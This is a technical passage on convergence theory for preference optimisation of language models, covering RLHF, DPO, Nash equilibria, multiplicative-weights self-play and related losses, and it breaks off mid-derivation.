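# Convergence guarantees and empirical performance in preference optimisation for language models

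## Preference optimisation as a game, and what a convergence guarantee says

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. It normally follows two earlier stages: pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers to prompts. In the preference stage, a person or another language model sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The approach spread partly because most people find it easier to say which of two summaries is better than to write a good one.

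The standard way to use such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative, appeared in 2023. Around the same time, researchers began to treat the problem as a game between two language models, in which the goal of each is to give the answers that the judge prefers. The game has an equilibrium, and several training methods come with a proof that they approach it. The methods' inventors also report better benchmark scores than for DPO or RLHF. Whether the proof explains the scores depends on what exactly the proof bounds.

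### Scores, RLHF and DPO

Preference data consist of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ is the answer that lost. Training adjusts a policy $\pi$, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over answers, so $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

Most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

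$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma(t), \qquad t = r(x,y)-r(x,y'), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1.4 points gives the higher-scoring response an 80% chance, and a lead of 2.2 points gives it 90%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change these probabilities.

RLHF first fits a reward model, a network that outputs $r$, to the comparisons. It then looks for the policy that solves

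$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts weight on answers that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ rarely gives. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the fine-tuned model that training starts from, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from it. The penalty is included because the reward model is only accurate near the answers it was trained on, and because without it the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

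This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by an exponential of its score. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and one leads by a single point, $\beta = 0.5$ makes the better one about 7 times as likely as the other, and $\beta = 0.1$ about 22,000 times.

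The catch is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model. RLHF therefore approaches $\pi^*$ by reinforcement learning, drawing answers and nudging the policy towards those with high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round this. Solving the formula for the score gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry only uses the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and the chance that one answer beats another depends on nothing but the probabilities that the two policies assign. Write $s_\pi(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the score that a policy implies, without the part that cancels. One can then fit the policy to the comparisons directly, by minimising

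$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is an ordinary classification loss. It raises the probability of winners relative to losers, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. DPO trains on an existing set of comparisons, without a separate reward model or new answers. On sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as RLHF or better. But the derivation assumes Bradley-Terry throughout. If no set of scores can produce the judge's preferences, the loss still has a minimum, but it is no longer the policy that a correct reward model would have selected.

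### Preferences without scores

A general preference model is any function that takes a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and returns the probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that the judge prefers $y$, provided that $P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1$. It doesn't have to give each answer a score, so its preferences can form a cycle, in which $a$ usually beats $c$, $c$ usually beats $d$ and $d$ usually beats $a$. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that no scores can represent such a cycle, because they would have to satisfy $r(a)>r(c)>r(d)>r(a)$. The combined preferences of a group of judges can form a cycle even if each judge is consistent.

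When preferences form a cycle, every answer may lose to some other, so it is no longer obvious what "best" means. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, which is about choosing among options from pairwise comparisons, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) proposed a solution from game theory, which is to look for a randomised choice instead of a single winner. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. It suits them because they already draw their answers at random.

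The game works as follows. Two players each choose a policy. The payoff to the player with $\pi$ is the win rate

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\,[\,P(y \succ y' \mid x)\,],$$

and the other player gets one minus that. A Nash equilibrium policy, which Dudík and colleagues call a von Neumann winner, is one that maximises the win rate against its worst opponent.

Such a policy wins at least half the time against every rival. To prove this, let $v$ be the highest worst-case win rate that any policy can achieve. The opponent can always pick the same policy as the player, and a policy scores one half against itself, so $v$ cannot exceed one half. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, $v$ stays the same if the opponent has to commit first. The player can then copy the opponent and score one half, so $v$ cannot be lower than one half. Therefore $v$ is one half, and the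 equilibrium policy wins at least that often against every rival.

"Every rival" means only the rivals that the game allows. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024), for instance, restricts the players to answers that the starting model could already produce. When one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer.

### A game with three answers

Liu and colleagues test training methods on a game small enough to solve by hand, with one prompt and three possible answers. The table gives the chance that the answer in the row beats the answer in the column.

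| | against *a* | against *b* | against *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| *b* | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| *c* | 20% | 90% | 50% |

So $b$ beats $a$, $c$ beats $b$, and $a$ beats $c$. Bradley-Terry fits this cycle badly. Under the model, odds of 9 to 1 for both $b$ over $a$ and $c$ over $b$ would imply odds of 81 to 1 for $c$ over $a$, a win rate of nearly 99%, but the true rate is 20%.

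To find the equilibrium, let the policy give the three answers with probabilities $p_a, p_b, p_c$. No answer may beat this mixture more than half the time. The mixture also ties with itself, so the win rates of the answers in it, weighted by how often it uses them, average to exactly one half. If all three answers are in use, each must therefore score exactly one half. Measuring win rates from 50%, that gives three equations:

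$$-0.4\,p_b + 0.3\,p_c = 0, \qquad 0.4\,p_a - 0.4\,p_c = 0, \qquad -0.3\,p_a + 0.4\,p_b = 0.$$

The middle equation gives $p_a = p_c$ and the last gives $p_b = \tfrac34 p_a$, so the equilibrium is $(4/11,\ 3/11,\ 4/11)$. Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin by which one of the other two beats the other. Answer $b$ has the smallest probability because the contest between $a$ and $c$ is the closest. An equilibrium must include all three answers, because if one were left out, the better of the remaining two would take all the probability, and the omitted answer beats it.

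### Distance from equilibrium

The usual measure of how far a policy is from equilibrium is the duality gap,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1} P(\pi_1 \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi_2} P(\pi \succ \pi_2) = 2\left(\max_{\pi_1} P(\pi_1 \succ \pi) - \tfrac12\right).$$

The gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half. It runs from 0, at an equilibrium, to 1, when some opponent always wins. In the three-answer game, the policy that always says $a$ has a gap of 0.8, because $b$ beats it 90% of the time. The policy $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, from which Liu and colleagues start their runs, has a gap of 0.28, with $c$ as its best opponent. The uniform policy has a gap of only about 0.07.

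Some theorems bound the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy instead. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give an inequality which implies that the gap is at most the square root of twice that divergence. They also note that a preference game typically has many equilibria. For example, if two answers tie with each other and beat all the others, any mixture of the two is an equilibrium. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) write that the equilibrium is unique, which is true of the game with a KL penalty added for both players but not of the plain game.

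### Average policies and final policies

Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi^1, \pi^2, \dots, \pi^T$, called iterates. Average-iterate convergence means that their equal mixture, $\bar\pi = \frac1T\sum_t \pi^t$, approaches an equilibrium, while last-iterate convergence means that the final policy $\pi^T$ does.

Averages come first in the theory because their gap follows almost at once from a much older quantity. The regret of a sequence of choices is the amount by which the best single choice, picked with hindsight, would have outscored it. In self-play each policy faces itself and scores exactly one half. The regret after $T$ rounds is therefore the best total margin above one half that a fixed opponent could have collected against $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^T$, and that total is $T$ times its margin against the mixture $\bar\pi$. Hence

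$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Regret}(T)}{T}.$$

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, prove the general version, in which the gap of the average equals the players' total regret divided by $T$. Any learning rule whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ therefore has an average-iterate guarantee. Swamy and colleagues showed that training a single policy against itself is enough.

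None of this constrains the individual policies. In the three-answer game, the policy could always answer $a$ in four of eleven rounds, always $b$ in three, and always $c$ in the other four. The average policy would then be exactly the equilibrium, with a gap of zero, but every individual policy would have a gap of at least 0.6. The most common self-play update behaves similarly, circling the equilibrium without settling on it.

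Cai and colleagues say a method has a last-iterate rate $f(T)$ only if the policy at every step $T$ has a gap of at most $f(T)$. Some earlier last-iterate results hold only at a final step fixed in advance. Any averaging method could meet that weaker condition by running for $T-1$ steps and returning the average as step $T$.

At a sublinear rate, the gap shrinks like a power of the number of steps $T$, such as $1/\sqrt{T}$ or $1/T$. At a linear rate, it shrinks by a constant factor at each step, like $\rho^T$ with $\rho<1$, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Cutting the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many steps at $1/\sqrt{T}$, ten times as many at $1/T$, and 22 more steps at a linear rate with $\rho = 0.9$. The linear rate's advantage is smaller when $\rho$ is very close to 1, as it can be in an unfavourable game, and some linear guarantees only start after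 a long initial phase. Each step in these theorems is one exact update of the whole distribution, which for a language model may take a full round of sampling and training.

### Why nobody deploys the average

To answer a prompt with the mixture $\bar\pi$, one picks one of the $T$ policies at random and draws an answer from it. If each policy is a table of three probabilities, one can instead average the tables to get a single policy. Averaging the weights of two language models, however, does not average the distributions they produce. Swamy and colleagues reduce a mixture to a single policy by assuming that the policy class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The class of policies that a network of fixed size can represent is not guaranteed to be convex.

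The remaining option is to keep every model. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the mixture after 42 rounds, the longest run Liu and colleagues attempted, would take about 670 gigabytes. They note that serving such a mixture would waste much compute and that, as far as they know, no one has done it. Munos and colleagues cite the memory required as a reason to want last-iterate convergence. In practice, developers release the last checkpoint or the one that does best on a validation test, and an average-iterate theorem covers neither.

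### What the theorem bounds and what the benchmark reports

A typical theorem bounds the gap, or the KL divergence to an equilibrium, in a game whose payoffs come from one particular preference model. A typical benchmark measures how often some judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of a fixed baseline. These two measures can rank policies differently even when they use the same preference model. If the baseline in the three-answer game always answers $c$, the policy that always answers $a$ beats it 80% of the time but has a gap of 0.8. The equilibrium policy has a gap of zero but scores only 50%, against this or any other baseline. Testing against more opponents helps only partly, because the gap depends on the best possible opponent and a tournament includes only those that somebody has trained.

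Most convergence analyses assume that the game is fixed and known, as Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, but in a real run the payoffs come from a learned preference model that makes errors. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* that when two answers are nearly tied, a small error can change which one the equilibrium favours. Such a reversal alone has little effect on the gap. If every estimated win rate is within 2 percentage points of the truth, the true gap exceeds the estimated one by at most 0.04. The true gap can be much larger than the estimate only when the win rates for some answers are far less accurate.

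Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, study a method that draws a batch of answers from the reference policy and solves the game among them. They bound its gap under the true preferences by $3\varepsilon C$, where $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error on answers from the reference policy and $C$ is a coverage term equal to one divided by the probability of that policy's rarest answer. They also construct games in which no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. With three equally likely answers and an error of 0.05, the bound is 0.45, which is already loose. For a language model, whose rarest answers have tiny probabilities, it exceeds 1 and so does not limit the gap.

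Experiments also differ in which judge they use. Munos and colleagues trained against their own preference model and had a separate language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the results. Liu and colleagues took their test prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark whose default judge is GPT-4, but deliberately replaced GPT-4 with the preference model used in training, which tests whether the policy improved at the game it was trained to play. A separate judge comes closer to measuring what users care about, but the convergence guarantee doesn't cover its verdicts. So when a self-play method beats DPO on a benchmark, its policy may have come closer to an equilibrium, or it may have won because of something else that changed along with the method, such as fresh answers in every round, more careful tuning, longer outputs or a judge whose preferences match those of the training judge.

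## Self-play with multiplicative weights: the average converges, the last policy cycles

Most self-play methods for language models imitate one update, multiplicative weights (MWU), which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire applied to repeated games in 1999. For a given prompt, let $w_t(y) = P(y \succ \pi^t)$ be the win rate of answer $y$ against the current policy $\pi^t$. The update multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its win rate:

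$$\pi^{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi^t(y)\,e^{\eta w_t(y)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_y \pi^t(y)\,e^{\eta w_t(y)}.$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how far the policy moves, and the normaliser $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula has the same form as the RLHF solution, with the win rate in place of the score, the current policy in place of the reference policy and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. The new policy therefore maximises $P(\pi \succ \pi^t) - \frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^t)$.

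MWU and RLHF differ when the update repeats. RLHF uses fixed scores, so the exponentials compound and the highest-scoring answer ends up with nearly all the probability. MWU uses win rates, which change with the policy. An answer that does well against the current policy becomes more common, which helps the answers that beat it.

### Why the average converges

The proof follows the distance from an arbitrary fixed policy $\pi$ to the current one. Taking the logarithm of the update and averaging over answers drawn from $\pi$ gives

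$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{t+1}) = \eta\,P(\pi \succ \pi^t) - \log Z_t. \tag{1}$$

So training moves towards any $\pi$ that beats the current policy by a large enough margin, and $Z_t$ determines how large. It is the average of $e^{\eta w_t(y)}$ over answers drawn from $\pi^t$. Their win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average one half, because a policy ties with itself. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, then gives $\log Z_t \le \eta/2 + \eta^2/8$. Put this into (1) and add up over $T$ rounds. The intermediate KL terms cancel, which leaves

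$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(P(\pi\succ\pi^t)-\tfrac12\Big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^1)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

For the best fixed opponent, the left side is the regret. That opponent can always be a single answer, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^1)$ is at most $D = \log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the starting policy gives to any answer. The right side is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{8D/T}$. Since the gap of the average policy is twice the regret divided by $T$,

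$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{2D}{T}}.$$

This is the $O(1/\sqrt T)$ rate. In the three-answer game, starting from $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, $D$ is $\log 5$, or about 1.6, and 322 rounds with $\eta = 0.2$ guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. The step size has to shrink as the planned number of rounds grows, because with a fixed $\eta$ the bound never falls below $\eta/4$.

The proof does not assume that preferences come from scores, but the bound depends on $D$, which is large for a language model. If the starting model assigns a probability of one half to each token (word fragment) of some 200-token answer, $D$ is at least 139. The bound then exceeds 1, the largest possible gap, for the first 277 rounds. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves the same rate in $T$ from an inequality of Freund and Schapire's, and treats the corresponding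 term as a "(large) constant".

### Why the last policy does not

Now let $\pi$ in equation (1) be an equilibrium $\pi^*$ that gives every answer positive probability. Against such an equilibrium every answer scores exactly one half, so $\pi^*$ in turn scores exactly one half against every policy, including $\pi^t$. The equation becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi^{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi^t) = \log Z_t - \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

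The right side is never negative, because an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. It is zero only when every answer has the same win rate against $\pi^t$, which makes $\pi^t$ an equilibrium. So no step of any size brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$ in KL. For small $\eta$, the increase is roughly $\eta^2/2$ times the variance of the win rates.

Here is one step of the three-answer game from $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ with $\eta = 1$.

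| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| probability before | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| win rate against the current policy | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| probability times $e^{\text{win rate}}$ | 0.295 | 0.792 | 0.569 |
| probability after | 0.178 | 0.478 | 0.343 |

The third row sums to $Z = 1.656$, whose logarithm is 0.5046. The KL from the equilibrium $(4/11, 3/11, 4/11)$ rises from 0.122 to 0.127, and the increase of 0.0046 equals $\log Z - \tfrac12$, in line with the identity. The duality gap falls slightly, from 0.28 to 0.276. The two measures can move in opposite directions over a few steps because the policy is circling the equilibrium, and the gap is smaller on some parts of the circuit than on others.

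The win rates determine the direction of the cycle. Answer $c$ gains while $b$ is common. Once $c$ is more than four thirds as common as $b$, the win rate of $a$ passes one half. When $a$ overtakes $c$, answer $b$ starts to recover, and the cycle repeats. A linear approximation to the update near the equilibrium gives a cycle of about 30 steps at $\eta = 1$, with the KL growing by about 4% per step. A smaller step size slows this outward spiral but cannot reverse it. At $\eta = 0.1$, a cycle takes about 300 steps and the KL grows by about 14% per cycle.

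The KL also grows without limit as the policy spirals. If the KL stayed below some bound, every answer's probability would stay above some positive floor, and the policy would remain at least as far from the equilibrium as it started. The KL would then increase by at least some fixed positive amount each round and eventually exceed the bound. So for any positive threshold, the probability of at least one answer falls below it at some point in training.

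The identity requires the equilibrium to give every answer positive probability. If the equilibrium leaves some answers out, $\pi^*$ can score more than one half against $\pi^t$, and the KL can fall as the policy moves probability away from those answers. If a single answer beats all the others, the policy converges to it when the step size is small enough.

Cycling also undermines a reassurance that Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, offer to anyone worried about deploying a single policy. They prove that each exact MWU step beats its predecessor:

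$$P(\pi^{t+1}\succ\pi^t) \ge \tfrac12 + \tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{t+1}\,\|\,\pi^t).$$

The new policy $\pi^{t+1}$ wins at least half the time against $\pi^t$, because it maximises the win rate minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi^t$, and staying at $\pi^t$ would score one half with no penalty. In the worked step, the new policy beats the old one 50.9% of the time. But when preferences cycle, each policy can beat its predecessor while moving further from the equilibrium.

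Swamy and colleagues showed this behaviour by training a simulated four-legged robot on a plane, with a judge that compared its final positions. Each direction lost to the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, and within a slice the position farther from the centre won. By symmetry, the equilibrium spreads evenly over all directions. During training, the robot's final positions kept moving in full circles, covering the directions evenly on average.

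### Approximating the update with reinforcement learning or a squared loss

An MWU step on a language model requires a network $\pi$ whose log-ratio $\ell(y) = \log\pi(y) - \log\pi^t(y)$ equals $\eta w_t(y) - \log Z_t$ for every answer $y$. Both terms are hard to compute exactly, because the win rate $w_t(y)$ is an average over all answers the current policy might generate and $Z_t$ is a sum over all possible answers. The practical methods differ mainly in how they handle $Z_t$.

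SPO, the algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to update the policy. The trainer samples from the current policy, rewards each sample with its win rate against other samples, and passes the rewards to a standard algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Swamy and colleagues justify this as an approximation to the multiplicative weights update (MWU). In their robot experiments, each sample competed against a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. The queue does not work for language models, because answers to different prompts are not comparable, so a trainer has to sample several answers to each prompt. They left language models to later work. The convergence theorem covers the exact update and the mixture of all policies, whereas the practical version returns the single policy that does best on validation data.

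SPPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, has nearly the same name but a different mechanism. It fits the log-ratio directly, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^t}\Big[\big(\ell(y) - \eta w_t(y) + \log Z_t\big)^2\Big].$$

If the network can represent the MWU update exactly, minimising this loss gives that update, and the average-iterate theorem applies. Wu and colleagues prove their theorem for this loss, but they trained with one that replaces $\log Z_t$ by $\eta/2$, so the target becomes $\eta(w_t(y) - \tfrac12)$. An answer should become more likely if it wins more than half the time, become less likely if it wins less than half the time, and stay equally likely if it wins exactly half the time.

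"Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment" replaces $\log Z_t$ with the constant $\eta/2$, which it justifies with a model of disorderly preferences. If a fair coin decides in advance which of any two answers always wins, then every answer's win rate against a large sample is close to one half, and $\log Z_t$ tends to $\eta/2$. If the answers instead have a strict ranking, the win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\log Z_t$ tends to $\log\big((e^\eta-1)/\eta\big)$. The two assumptions give nearly the same value at $\eta=1$ (0.50 and 0.54), but at $\eta=1000$, the value used in the paper's experiments, they give 500 and about 993. The paper chooses $\eta/2$ because intransitive human preferences are part of its motivation, and suggests that the constant could also be tuned.

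The effect of the substitution can be worked out exactly. Expanding the square shows that, apart from terms that do not depend on $\pi$, the loss with the constant equals the loss with the true normaliser plus

$$2\Big(\log Z_t - \frac\eta2\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^t\,\|\,\pi).$$

The bracket is the same quantity that measured the drift away from equilibrium. It is never negative, so the constant acts as an extra penalty on leaving the current policy. In the worked step, the penalty has a weight of only 0.009 and shortens the step by about half a percent. This fits the simulations of Liu and colleagues, in which SPPO cycles through the three-answer game much as MWU does. When $\eta$ is large and the win rates differ, the penalty can be substantial and the step is no longer close to MWU.

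Wu and colleagues also argue that the constant doesn't need to be accurate. They interpret the squared loss as a form of policy gradient, where subtracting any constant from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. That holds only while the samples come from the policy being trained. SPPO draws its samples once, at the start of each round, so the argument is exact for the first gradient step and weakens as the policy changes.

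A stronger argument for SPPO concerns sparse data. Methods that compare two answers usually constrain only the difference $\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)$ between winner and loser. A network can widen that difference by making the loser much less likely while the winner's probability stays the same, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that observed this with DPO. SPPO sets a separate target for each answer. With one pair and a clear winner, the targets are $+\eta/2$ for the winner and $-\eta/2$ for the loser.

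### Losses on pairs of answers: IPO, REBEL and DNO

The alternative to guessing $\log Z_t$ is to cancel it by comparing two answers, as DPO does. Under MWU

$$\ell(y) - \ell(y') = \eta\,\big(w_t(y) - w_t(y')\big),$$

and a loss on pairs never has to mention $Z_t$.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this without estimating win rates at all. In its iterative form the trainer draws two answers independently from $\pi^t$, asks the judge once which is better, and minimises

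$$\Big(\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l) - \frac\eta2\Big)^2.$$

To find the minimum, take a pair $y, y'$, let $p$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y$, and write $h = \ell(y)-\ell(y')$. The average of the loss over the judge's possible verdicts is

$$p\Big(h-\frac\eta2\Big)^2 + (1-p)\Big(h+\frac\eta2\Big)^2 = \Big(h - \eta\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

So IPO regresses the difference in log-ratios on the judge's preference for that pair. When preferences cycle, no $\ell$ fits every pair, and the best compromise comes from averaging over opponents. With $y'$ drawn from $\pi^t$, setting the derivative with respect to $\ell(y)$ to zero gives $\ell(y) = \eta w_t(y) + \text{constant}$, which is exactly one MWU step. The average-iterate theorem therefore covers iterative IPO with exact minimisation, and the last policy drifts as it does under MWU.

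The derivation assumes two independent draws from the current policy. In their language-model runs, Liu and colleagues instead sampled five answers per prompt and kept only the best and worst. This probably gives a clearer signal per comparison, but the opponents in the data are no longer typical answers from $\pi^t$, so minimising the loss no longer gives exactly the MWU step.

*REBEL* (Gao et al., 2024) reduces reinforcement learning to a sequence of least-squares problems. The network fits $\ell(y)-\ell(y')$ to $\eta\,(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $r$ is a reward. If the reward is the win rate $w_t$, the exact minimum is again an MWU step and the theorem applies. However, *REBEL* uses reward models and leaves preference models as an open question. With a fixed reward model, the policy doesn't cycle, because the scores don't depend on the current policy.

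Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) replaces the square with a cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers use. For each pair, Rosset and colleagues define a target $z$ and a prediction $\hat z$,

$$z = \sigma\big(w_t(y) - w_t(y')\big), \qquad \hat z = \sigma\Big(\tfrac1\eta\big(\ell(y)-\ell(y')\big)\Big),$$

and minimise $-z\log\hat z - (1-z)\log(1-\hat z)$. The minimum is at $\hat z = z$, which is the MWU relation between the two answers. Because one choice of $\ell$ satisfies this relation for every pair at once, the pairs can come from any source that covers the relevant answers, including a stronger model. IPO lacks this freedom, since its averaging works only against opponents from $\pi^t$.

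Rosset and colleagues also bound the error of a single step, measured as the expected squared distance between the learned policy and the exact update. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of pairs and proportional to a coefficient that grows when the sampled answers cover the two policies poorly. It assumes that the network can represent the exact update. They expect, but do not prove, that these errors simply add to the average-iterate bound of Swamy and colleagues. In theory, DNO returns the mixture of all its policies, but in practice it returns the one that does best on validation data.

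They trained with yet another loss, the DPO loss with $\pi^t$ as the reference, which amounts to setting $z=1$ for every pair. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so a $z$ computed from them can never exceed $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and for $c$ against $a$ in the worked step it is 0.56. With a target of 0.56 the cross-entropy has its minimum at a definite log-ratio, but with a target of 1 it keeps falling as the log-ratio grows. The size of the step then depends on conflicts between pairs and on when training stops.

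They justify this by noting that multiplying both the win rates and the KL coefficient by a constant $k$ leaves the exact update unchanged but pushes the target towards 1. With $k = 12$, the target for $c$ against $a$ rises from 0.56 to 0.95. The larger coefficient in the loss weakens the error bound, so they keep only pairs with a wide margin, for which a moderate $k$ is enough.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently rebuilt the practical version and concluded that it does not inherit the guarantees. As in the original, their margins came from a language model that graded answers from 0 to 6, and a two-point lead on that scale is not a calibrated difference in win rate. They set the coefficient to 0.1 and did not vary it, so the argument about units remains untested. They did vary the minimum margin from one point to five,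 which cut the number of training pairs from 148,764 to 1,815 and changed the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate by at most 2.4 points. There was no sign that a wider margin improves the approximation, though the amount of training also changed. They did not evaluate the mixture of policies either, which is the only object for which DNO has an equilibrium guarantee.

### Why iterative DPO has no such theorem

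The practical form of DNO is close to iterative DPO. Each round of iterative DPO samples fresh answers from the current model, has them judged, and runs DPO with that model as the reference. Wu and colleagues say there is no proof that iterative DPO reaches an equilibrium, but Swamy and colleagues suggest that it may find one on average if updates are frequent enough.

A single round of DPO can miss the equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues construct a game in which $a$ beats $b$ 70% of the time, $b$ always beats $c$, and $c$ always beats $a$. The equilibrium is $(5/12, 5/12, 1/6)$, but with a uniform reference policy, the uniform policy has a lower DPO loss for every value of $\beta$.

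To see what repeated rounds do, suppose each round minimises the loss exactly on pairs drawn from $\pi^t$. Let $s(y) = \beta\,\ell(y)$ be the score that the new policy implies. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^t}\big[\sigma\big(s(y) - s(y')\big)\big] = w_t(y).$$

The fitted scores thus reproduce each answer's win rate against the current policy, even when no scores could reproduce the individual preferences. If all win rates are close to one half, $\sigma$ is nearly linear, with slope one quarter, and the solution is $s(y) \approx 4\,(w_t(y) - \tfrac12)$ plus a constant. Iterative DPO is then approximately MWU with a step size of $4/\beta$, which supports Swamy and colleagues' suggestion.

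Typical values of $\beta$ make that step very large. With $\beta = 0.1$, one exact round from $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ puts about 99.9% of the probability on $c$, and the next puts about 94% on $a$. Liu and colleagues observed similar jumps between near-deterministic policies in their simulations. With real samples the second jump might not happen, because after the first round the model would give answer $a$ only about once in 60,000 attempts.

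The proof would still fail with a smaller step, because it needs the exponent to be a win rate. Win rates are linear in the opponent, so an answer's average win rate over all rounds equals its win rate against the average policy, which is why low regret implies a small gap. Iterative DPO's fitted scores are not linear in the opponent. They are also unbounded, since an answer that always wins gets an infinite score, whereas the bound on $\log Z_t$ needs payoffs between 0 and 1. When every answer ties against the current policy, the fitted scores are all equal and iterative DPO leaves the policy unchanged, as MWU does. From any other starting policy, there is no known guarantee that its average policy approaches an equilibrium.

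## Pulling the policy towards a reference: last-iterate convergence through regularisation

Under plain MWU, each step pushes the policy away from an equilibrium by an amount of order $\eta^2$, and nothing pulls it back. If a KL penalty discourages both players from moving away from a reference policy, the final policy converges at a linear rate. However, it converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which can still lose to some opponents. Later methods try to remove this bias by replacing the reference from time to time.

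### A game in which both players pay

The penalised game that Munos and colleagues proposed for language models has the payoff

$$P(\pi\succ\pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The player with $\pi$ loses payoff in proportion to its own distance from the reference and gains the amount its opponent loses in the same way. The coefficient $\tau$ scales both penalties. The two payoffs still sum to one, so the value of the game is still one half. The penalty makes each player's payoff strictly concave in its own policy, so the game has exactly one equilibrium, called the regularised equilibrium, which I will write as $\pi_\tau$.

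Against an opponent who plays $\pi_\tau$, a player faces an ordinary RLHF problem, in which the reward of an answer is its win rate against $\pi_\tau$ and $\tau$ takes the place of $\beta$. The best reply must be $\pi_\tau$ itself, so the RLHF formula gives

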